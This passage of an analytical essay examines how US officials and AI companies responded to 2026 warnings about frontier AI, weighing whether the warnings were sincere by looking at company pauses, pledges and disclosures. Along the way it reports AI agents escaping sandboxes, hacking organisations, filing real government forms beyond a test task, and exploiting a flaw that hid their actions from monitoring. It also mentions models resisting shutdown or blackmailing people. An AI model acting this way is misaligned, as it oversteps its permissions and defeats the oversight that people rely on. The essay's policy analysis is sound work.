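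Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was already promoting a bipartisan bill to require developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person could use. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican and Lieu's co-sponsor on the kill-switch bill, asked for caution and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

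None of the measures Solender lists would have given a developer money or a contract. Two years earlier, a bipartisan group of senators had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards, a proposal that a critic could count as a late result of the 2023 extinction statement. But Congress did little about it, and when alarm was much greater, the members who responded mostly wanted to study or restrain the companies.

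House leaders showed no urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a bill on data centres but no broader attempt to regulate AI. Some Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027 if they won. Coxon failed to convince one senior Democrat on a committee, even though he was no longer selling anything. "I think he's wrong," the Democrat said anonymously, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

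Amodei published his call to slow the industry on 12 September. Two days later Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report. Vice President JD Vance was also cautious, and Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Senator Josh Hawley was an exception among Republicans. He had opened an investigation into OpenAI the week before, after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

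### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Fifteen days after the "conspiracy" remark, Trump signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies, who agreed to measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it four days after the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The government was thus treating the company as a partner in safety while the label remained in force.

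On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Developers had used that term for a future technology that might escape human control, but he applied it to existing AI. He also described AI as a transformation potentially bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He had adopted the companies' term without their fear, which is the kind of selective response critics of the warnings have in mind. Still, Trump was enthusiastic about AI long before this and may simply have liked the term.

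On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reports that Trump wanted it to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its members include Pete Hegseth, and Sacks takes part from outside. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum justifying the label on Anthropic. A company hoping that its warnings would win it sympathetic officials would be unlikely to choose these people.

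The task force's first case was small. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. The task force nevertheless declared that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. According to MeriTalk's *AI Cop on the Beat* (2026), Clayton said on television that the public wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat". He cited the visa forms as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

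Officials responded faster to twenty useless forms than they had to most predictions of human extinction. The forms were a specific incident on the government's own website, so officials could see what to ask for. Anthropic came under closer supervision because it had reported the incident itself.

The task force met formally for the first time on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter and agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. Members did not discuss new laws or rules. If the 120 days run from that meeting, the task force's recommendations are due on 12 February 2027. Sacks, who regards the companies' proposals as self-serving, co-chairs the president's science and technology council and will help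 to oversee the study if that council writes it.

Michael took charge of designing a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November he described progress on national standards for such reports. The officials also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

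*توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' account of a Bloomberg report, says that the force went further at a meeting, apparently in November. Its leaders urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Bloomberg saw this as a move from threats to incentives, since the force had warned the same companies of unspecified consequences a month before.

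Relief from liability is the clearest example of patronage in this history, because it protects companies from rules. Officials offered it because companies might otherwise hide incidents. It resembles older arrangements in aviation, where regulators who want information about mistakes are more lenient with pilots who report their own. The relief would help a company that had never warned of anything as much as one that had.

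The Justice Department set up its own task force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the founding memorandum, dated 13 October and announced on 5 November, directs prosecutors to coordinate cases involving AI and to protect America's lead from foreign states and criminals who misuse the technology. They will also advise on proposals that encourage innovation "without burdensome regulation". Developers could be defendants or victims whom the department defends.

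On 3 December members of the force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set. By the end of 2026 each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum standards for internal controls and would aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. These commitments can be checked, but the companies face no stated penalty for missing them. In its first two months the force held meetings, set deadlines, began work on a reporting system and commissioned a study. The published accounts of its meetings mention no funding for developers.

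### Washington's irritation

On 24 October Axios published a report headlined "Washington's message to AI execs: Please shut up". Коммерсантъ's *Axios* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says that members of Congress and White House officials had come to see the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic as an enormous political burden. They complained that the executives kept predicting catastrophe when they should have been persuading the public of AI's benefits, and that they swung between promises of prosperity and predictions of doom. The officials' main advice was to do less and say less.

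According to Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, a Bulgarian account of the same report, Senator John Curtis said he could hardly imagine a group more cut off from the daily lives of ordinary Americans, and Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of causing panic. Even lawmakers who favour wider use of AI thought the warnings created needless anxiety.

Some of the anger had other causes. Officials believed Anthropic had been late to tell them about its models' activity on government websites. The company denied this, saying it informed the White House and the agencies as soon as it finished its internal checks. Critics also disliked a clause in Anthropic's draft bill that defined a catastrophic incident as one causing at least 50 deaths, and they thought OpenAI's proposals were too vague. Republicans also worried about elections, because Democrats were using the AI billionaires'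 closeness to Trump against them.

The Axios report is some evidence against the argument that the warnings advertise strategic value. Officials who took the warnings as an offer should have wanted to hear more of them, at least in private, but these officials wanted the companies to promote AI's benefits in public. Officials could still want the technology and dislike the warnings, since a senator who believes that America must lead in AI has good reason to resent executives who frighten voters about it. Axios's sources were also mostly politicians and their staff, and intelligence officers, who don't face elections, may see the matter differently.

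### The appeals of 30 November

The companies didn't take the advice. On 30 November, four years after the release of ChatGPT, the leaders of four companies spoke within hours of one another, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei asked Congress for binding limits, including power for the government to block training. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

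Burnham's pact is the clearest official response outside the United States. It would bind developers and offer them nothing in return, except perhaps the assurance that their competitors would be bound too. Britain has less at stake than the United States in the contest with China, so a warning may be more likely to lead the British government to regulate than to compete.

In Washington Sacks again called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that the required audits and assessments are fixed costs, which big developers can absorb more easily than firms that make many small, specialised models. He has a point, since a $10 million compliance bill would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year and 20 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. But if Congress sets the threshold so that the law covers only the most powerful models, most small firms would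 pay nothing. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that people can download and alter. A law written to meet that concern would impose the fixed costs on small firms again.

Anthropic also disclosed that day that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. At the meeting on 3 December, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that such discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The warning directly concerned national security, and officials checked it and reassured people. They seem to have been right to do so, though an official bent on treating AI as an emergency could easily have used the warning to raise alarm.

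Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had enacted none of the limits he wanted. The legislation most likely to pass concerned chips. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei backed three bills to tighten export restrictions, and that lawmakers were negotiating to add them to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. If the defence bill passes with those restrictions while the safety proposals wait, Congress will have adopted the part of Amodei's programme that restrains his Chinese competitors but not the part that restrains Anthropic. Amodei may sincerely want both, but a critic could still say that the warnings had helped the company more than they had constrained it.

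### The reactions sorted

| Date in 2026 | What officials did | Kind | Nearest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May | Britain's AISI tested Mythos | Control, by consent | The Mythos announcement |
| 2 June | Trump suggested a 30-day review of new models | Control, voluntary | Mythos, among other causes |
| June | The White House used export controls against Anthropic | Control, binding | Weak safeguards in Fable |
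| 15 July | The White House linked developers with essential services | Patronage: access | Software flaws that AI can find |
| Early September | Hawley investigated OpenAI | Control | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 8–11 September | Members proposed AI bills and Republican leaders planned no broad one | Dismissal by those in charge | Coxon's resignation |
| 14 September | Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" | Dismissal | Executives' calls for oversight |
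| 29 September | Trump signed an accord with the companies | Control, voluntary | Breaches and public concern |
| Late September | The Federal Trade Commission moved to investigate developers | Control | Fears about product safety |
| 4 October | Trump created the Super Intelligence Force | Control, advisory so far | Breaches and public concern |
| October | The force demanded immediate reports of incidents | Control, without a stated penalty | The visa forms |
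| 24 October | Officials told executives to say less | Dismissal | Repeated talk of catastrophe |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announced its task force | Control and patronage | Misuse of AI, including by foreign states |
| November | The force urged agencies to limit liability | Patronage: relief from rules | Companies' reluctance to report |
| 3 December | The White House played down the encryption discoveries | Dismissal | Anthropic's disclosure |
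| 3 December | The force and the companies set dates for audits | Control, voluntary | The accord |

Nine of the 16 reactions count as control, four as dismissal, two as patronage and one as a mixture. The count is only a rough guide, because a single large contract would outweigh several meetings. Some of the sorting is also debatable. Someone who thinks the voluntary accord mostly protects the companies from real laws would move it to patronage, along with the June review and the December deadlines, and control would then lead by only six to five. The critics' case therefore depends heavily on whether voluntary oversight constrains the companies or protects them from laws, and the companies' conduct after the deadlines pass will be better evidence of that than their signatures were.

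The export order is the only measure in the table known to have taken a model off the market. Governments mostly responded to loud warnings in 2026 with weak oversight and a good deal of irritation. They rarely gave developers direct support, and when they did, it took the form of access and legal relief.

### Other explanations

It is hard to credit or blame the warnings for any of this, mainly because real incidents were also raising concern. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes the growing concern to developers' loss of control over their models in recent cyber incidents. Bloomberg likewise reports that Trump formed the task force after a series of breaches by AI models had raised public concern to a level he could no longer ignore. The warnings may have taught officials how to interpret the breaches. Someone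 who has heard of loss of control sees an agent that files visa forms by mistake as an early symptom, where others see a software bug. But counting the reactions that followed an incident does not measure that influence.

Competition with China discourages regulation. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (CityNews, 2026) reports that Trump resists anything that could hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition and the stock market. This would explain why he preferred voluntary measures, why export restrictions moved ahead of safety law, and why developers who had issued no warnings received support.

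Ordinary politics was also a factor. A September poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and an election was approaching. The Democrats won control of Congress in November, which made safety laws more likely whatever the executives said on the 30th. Lobbyists can also win access for a company without any help from its warnings. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, its highest quarterly total, and that OpenAI also set a record.

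Some failures to act had little to do with AI. Three days after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) predicted that the executives' grand proposals might come to nothing because Congress had a long record of getting stuck on technology policy, including years of failure to agree on privacy and social media. Congress's inaction is therefore weak evidence that its members disbelieved the warnings.

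### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare companies that warn loudly with companies that don't, before and after a warning:

effect of the warning = (change in support for the loud company) − (change in support for the quiet company)

Suppose annual government sales rise from $100 million to $140 million for the loud company and from $100 million to $130 million for the quiet one. The warning explains at most $10 million of the loud company's $40 million gain, because whatever raised the quiet company's sales, such as fear of China, probably raised the loud company's too. The researcher would have to choose quiet companies with comparable products and decide beforehand what counts as loud and what counts as support.

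The method fails if one company's warning makes the whole industry look strategically valuable. Part of the quiet company's extra $30 million would then come from its rival's warning, and the subtraction would hide that effect. Comparing governments would help, because an American company's warning reaches London and Ottawa as well as Washington, and those governments differ in how much they fear China and in whether they could ever own the leading models.

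There are also very few companies to compare. Six sent representatives to the meeting on 3 December. If support had nothing to do with warnings, the company with the loudest warnings would still get the most support one time in six. Three governments deciding independently would all produce that result by chance only once in 216 times, but allied governments share intelligence and copy one another's policies, so a coincidence would be more likely than that.

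Private records would help explain officials' reasons more than better calculations would. Memoranda written before the June order, or notes by officials whom Anthropic briefed on Mythos, could show whether anyone argued that a model's danger was a reason to help the company that made it. The Pentagon contracts became public only because journalists sued for them. Until someone obtains similar records from the White House, the public can see what officials did after each warning but can only guess why.

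## What developers gave up and what that says about sincerity

Developers' private reasons are as hard to see as officials', but developers also act in public. A company that believes its own warnings should sometimes give up something it wants because of them. Economists have worked out when such a sacrifice is good evidence of belief.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the simplest case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). One person knows something, another has to act on it, and the first can send any message without giving anything up. The listener can learn a lot if the two want the same outcome. As their interests diverge, the messages become vaguer, until the listener learns nothing because the speaker would send the same message whatever the truth was. Economists call such messages cheap talk, and even a true warning is cheap talk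 if the speaker gives up nothing to issue it.

Michael Spence had already described a solution in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Every job applicant claims to be able, and the employer can't tell who is. If able people find it easier to get through university, a degree may be worth the effort only for them, so the employer can treat it as evidence of ability even if the courses taught nothing useful. If a degree were equally easy for everyone, the employer could learn nothing about ability from it.

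A sacrifice by an AI company works the same way. Delaying a model may cost a cynical developer as much money as a frightened one, but the frightened one believes it gets a lower chance of disaster in return. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* applies this reasoning to economic sanctions, which hurt the country that imposes them, so only a government that cares strongly about the issue will impose them.

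CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that Helen Toner directs, has applied the theory to AI. It describes four ways to make a signal costly:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, such as the cost of building test facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as when a developer agrees to continuing checks on its systems.
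- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender may recover them, as with research into models that people can understand better.

Much of developers' safety spending belongs in the last group. Research that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, so a company with no fear of catastrophe would still pay for some of it.

### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a new model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, and its developer is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. A sincere developer can misjudge the danger, so it warns the public 90 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. A strategic developer warns 90 per cent of the time whether or not the model is dangerous.

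Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous, and developers would warn about 270 of those. They would also warn about 350 of the 700 harmless ones, 35 by honest mistake and 315 for effect. Of the 620 models they would warn about, 270 would be dangerous, so a warning raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 30 per cent to about 44 per cent.

Now suppose some developers who warn also pause their work. Sincere developers pause 60 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't, and strategic ones pause 10 per cent of the time either way. About 128 of the 620 warnings would come with a pause, and about 95 of those would concern dangerous models. A warning with a pause would therefore raise the chance of danger to about 74 per cent.

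An independent test can further raise the chance that a danger is real, without anyone stopping work. Suppose a test is eight times as likely to confirm a real danger as a false one. A confirmation then multiplies the odds after a warning, which were 270 to 350, by eight. This raises the chance that the danger is real to about 86 per cent, whatever the developer's motive.

| What outsiders observe | Chance that the danger is real | Chance that the developer is sincere |
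|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 50% |
| A warning | 44% | 27% |
| A warning and a pause | 74% | 65% |
| A warning and a test that confirms it | 86% | 44% |

In this example, the warning makes it less likely that the developer is sincere, because strategic developers warn much more often than sincere ones. The best evidence is the pause for judging the company and the test for judging the model.

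The result for the pause depends heavily on how often strategic developers would pause anyway. If they paused 60 per cent of the time instead of 10, a warning with a pause would imply about a 46 per cent chance of danger, hardly more than a warning alone. A strategic company might pause to protect itself in court, to fix its own security or to look responsible.

A pause can be evidence of danger even if the developer acts out of self-interest. Suppose strategic developers pause 40 per cent of the time when the danger is real, because an accident would hurt them too, and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. If a developer warned of danger and paused, the chance that the danger was real would then be about 80 per cent, even though the developer would be about as likely to be strategic as sincere.

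### OpenAI's pauses

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*, published in September.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company halted training and internal use of its frontier models until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between systems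 and reached the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving its training and testing into an offline environment.

A company acting strategically would probably have paused too. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and binding rules. The holes in its defences also threatened its own property. The September pause is slightly better evidence of sincerity than the August one, because a company that wanted only to look responsible could have fixed the configuration error and carried on. Instead, OpenAI kept its researchers from using its best models for 11 days.

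The pause was also hard for outsiders to follow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. This three-week delay makes the pause weaker evidence of the company's sincerity.

Shelving a finished model costs more than a short pause, because competitors can win the customers who would have bought it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September over its researchers' safety concerns. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. But business customers don't want an agent that ignores its permissions, and OpenAI might have had to pay for any damage the agent caused. The decision is therefore better evidence that the model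 misbehaved than that OpenAI's leaders fear a catastrophe.

OpenAI's reported decision to delay its stock-market listing until 2027 doesn't belong among these sacrifices, because Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) mentioned it in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* on 8 July, before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's first pause also followed an incident. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. At the end of August it said in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The explanations that fit OpenAI's pauses also fit this one.

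The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is better evidence, because nothing forced it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him saying its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and not to respond to a particular incident. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, it also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects including alignment.

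Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Amodei wrote that such steps had led to "costly delays".

He didn't put a figure on the cost, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. Current models would keep selling during a delay, so the loss would be only the extra revenue from the next model. If, for illustration, that model would have raised revenue by 10 per cent, a six-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion in sales.

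Slower growth is a bigger problem for Anthropic than that figure suggests. Customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of the company's computing costs are fixed, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors slower growth could strain its finances. It had $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within 12 months, also about $1.3 billion a week. But it can serve customers with chips it isn't using for pretraining, and it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford a six-week delay.

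Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. They may have risen because Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors, or for reasons unrelated to the essay. Anthropic couldn't have counted on that reaction when it chose to delay, but a sacrifice that investors welcome is a weak signal of sincerity. The founders can't easily have delayed the release for a quick profit, because they had agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year.

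The company had other reasons to look careful. Nolan writes that it faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, which it once considered its closest ally and from which it recruits. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. A record of delaying models for safety would help a company defend itself against such claims. Part of the extra time went into securing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which a company would want to protect from theft in any case.

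The lawsuit also shows that warnings can create legal risk. A company that has said for years that its products might kill people will struggle to argue that it didn't know the danger. Even a company that issued warnings purely for strategy would have to weigh the publicity against that risk, so the warnings are some evidence of sincerity.

Outsiders also can't check whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November, and large engineering projects often run late. But a delay that was coming anyway would not so easily explain why Anthropic moved 100 skilled people off the work that brings in customers. That move is the best evidence of sincerity among the pauses, though it falls well short of proof.

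### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had earlier constrained itself by promising to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, but it gradually weakened that constraint. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter essay, the October 2024 version of its safety policy replaced some numerical limits with broader descriptions. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later to 1.7. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with regular risk reports and a set of safety goals that it calls nonbinding.

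Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month that it dropped the promise. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* emphasises that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it loosened its commitments, but the company was growing so quickly that the same was true of almost everything it did. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives revenue of $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Dropping the promise did little to put investors off, since they valued the company at $965 billion by May, but the timing isn't evidence that they demanded the change.

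A sincere company could drop the pledge out of worry that less careful companies would take over. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which fits that motive. But a strategic company would drop the pledge at about the same time, because the promise did not constrain it while models were weak and was likely to do so as they approached the danger thresholds. The change is therefore poor evidence of insincerity, but good evidence that Anthropic may drop promises about its own conduct when they begin to constrain it.

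Two days later Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, at a cost that Anthropic later put in the billions. By refusing, Anthropic kept two limits on what a customer could do with Claude. Earlier that week it had abandoned the pledge, which restricted its own ability to compete, before keeping it had cost anything.

This history makes Amodei's later promises harder to rely on. He said on the day the shares began trading that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added. No outsider can enforce these promises.

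Anthropic's founders would find it hard to blame shareholders, though. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, the seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the ordinary vote through a single special share. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. Founders of other technology companies have kept control for ordinary reasons, so this arrangement doesn't prove unusual concern about safety. But it gives Anthropic's leaders the power to slow down if they want to.

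### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a share sale (Anthropic, 2026), so for most of the period after Mythos its warnings also reached people who might soon buy its shares. If the warnings were meant to attract investors, they should have been most prominent in the prospectus.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing was about risk, including models that might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS that long lists of risks are common in such filings. American law lets investors sue a company that leaves an important risk out of a prospectus, so a company acting strategically would include these warnings even if it thought them far-fetched, and their inclusion is almost no evidence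 of sincerity.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who disliked Anthropic's draft bill, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating problems with controlling its models as fairly ordinary, and trying to sound like a normal company. A sceptical Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), instead called the company's effort to warn investors remarkable. The columnist was comparing Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with its own earlier statements, which is the more useful comparison here. A company that thought talk of extinction raised its share price would be unlikely to tone it down when selling $81 billion of stock, although its lawyers may have preferred bland language.

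Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but wouldn't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later Anthropic delayed a model on its own, which went further than he had expected. But he found that its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. In November Amodei asked Congress to prevent the full version of that process. The two positions are compatible because a law that bound every company would leave Anthropic no worse off against its rivals, so a strategic company could support it.

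Lobbying spending is a poor guide to motive because it is so small relative to revenue. Anthropic spent a record $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.03 per cent of its revenue of roughly $4.7 billion. Sincere and strategic companies would both spend that much. Companies' policy requests are better evidence, especially when a company asks for rules that could stop its own work. But a company risks little by asking for something Congress is unlikely to grant. By that standard, Amodei's November proposal was more serious than his September essay, because the elections in between had made a law more likely.

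Anthropic's promised gift of shares to a public benefit fund is worth about $55 billion at the offer price, counting only shares already issued. That is far more than a six-week delay could plausibly cost. The gift is good evidence that the company wants to do some good or to be liked, but not that its models are dangerous, since a company could give away as much without expecting a catastrophe.

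### Sorting the record

| Act | Cost to the company | Why a strategic company might do it anyway | Evidence of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Delayed training | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Weak |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days without training or using its best models | Security holes, threat of regulation | Weak to moderate |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales | Customers don't want a disobedient agent | Moderate |
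| Anthropic's August pause | Several weeks of some training | Its models had hacked three organisations | Weak |
| Anthropic's November delay | Six weeks and over 100 staff moved | Lawsuit, reputation, theft of models | Moderate to strong |
| Anthropic's warnings in its prospectus | Little | Legal duty to investors | None |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | None visible | The pledge might soon have become expensive | Slightly against |

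The ratings are judgements, and a critic could reasonably lower most of them by one step. No single row settles the argument. The acts also aren't independent, because pressure from the same lawsuits and reporters might lead a company to take several of them.

### Disclosure and inspection

The companies differed more clearly in how they handled bad news than in their pauses. KTVU reports that Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing 141,000 test runs and announced them on its website. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Both companies had a reason to keep quiet, and Google acted more like a strategic company would. Anthropic may also have expected the breaches to come out, since OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face attack nine days earlier.

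Letting inspectors in comes closest to meeting Spence's condition, because inspectors could expose a developer that exaggerates its models' abilities or hides their faults but pose little risk to one that describes its models truthfully.

OpenAI has accepted some of this exposure by letting METR and Redwood Research review its internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. Their findings, published on 22 October, included several new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said they hadn't verified the fixes. The review is therefore independent evidence of the vulnerabilities, but not of the repairs.

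## What changes when AI is treated as a security matter

A sincere and accurate warning can still lead to bad policy. Officials who treat AI as a security matter tend to focus on dangers security agencies already handle, and they make more of their decisions out of public view. Critics of the industry complained about both effects well before Anthropic announced Mythos.

### Plagues and target lists

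Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers have fixed on one fear, that AI will help somebody build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West later accused the industry of "safety revisionism".

If dangerous abilities appear when a model becomes large enough, a government needs to know who is training the largest models and to keep those models away from its enemies. President Biden's order of October 2023 therefore required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data were mostly biological sequences. Developers also had to report who held the model's weights and how those weights were protected.

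Khlaaf and colleagues think that neither computing thresholds nor limits on weights work. In 2024 almost no model had reached the threshold, and researchers had built smaller copies that performed as well as larger models. Even without the weights, an attacker can sometimes recover parts of a model's training data, or imitate the model, by sending it questions.

A computing-power threshold above almost every existing model makes sense if the aim is advance notice of the next one, although computing power is a rough guide to ability. The case against protecting weights is weaker. The research cited for it extracted only one layer of a commercial model through its public interface, whereas a thief with all the weights can run the whole model and remove its safeguards.

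The best point Khlaaf and colleagues make is that the reporting threshold did not cover the AI that armies use for intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and finding targets. They warn that developers train models on ordinary personal data scraped from the web or bought from brokers. A military user can draw on that information to decide whom to watch or attack, and so can a foreign army that buys or copies the model. In February 2024 Biden restricted sales of Americans' bulk personal data to hostile countries, but the restrictions did not cover models trained on such data.

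Their main example is Israel's use in Gaza of the systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which relied on personal data and, they say, contributed to a heavy civilian death toll. None was a foundation model, the general-purpose kind that frontier developers sell, but companies were already offering foundation models to the military. Primer Technologies, for example, advertised a platform that would write targeting reports from public sources.

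Events have supported them on targeting, since American forces reportedly used Claude to identify targets in Iran in 2026. Their claim that such models cannot solve tasks outside their training data is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents found previously unknown software flaws.

The government had set some limits on military uses of AI. In the same month that *Mind the Gap* came out, Biden issued a framework for national-security agencies that banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required extra safeguards for others. But agencies could waive the safeguards and did most of the checking themselves.

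The most prominent public argument about using AI for surveillance and targeting came in 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on both. According to *Mind the Gap*, talk of engineered plagues had hidden these uses, yet the company that talked most about such plagues forced them into public debate. But the dispute was about a contract, and the courts decided whether the government could shut out a supplier. They left open when a commander may rely on a commercial model to choose a target.

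### What happened to the rules

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the duty to report large training runs. Days later he signed a new AI order, which Abiri cites as evidence that the president saw safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership". The Biden administration had issued an export rule in its last week that covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those whose weights aren't published. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would scrap that rule, days before companies had to comply.

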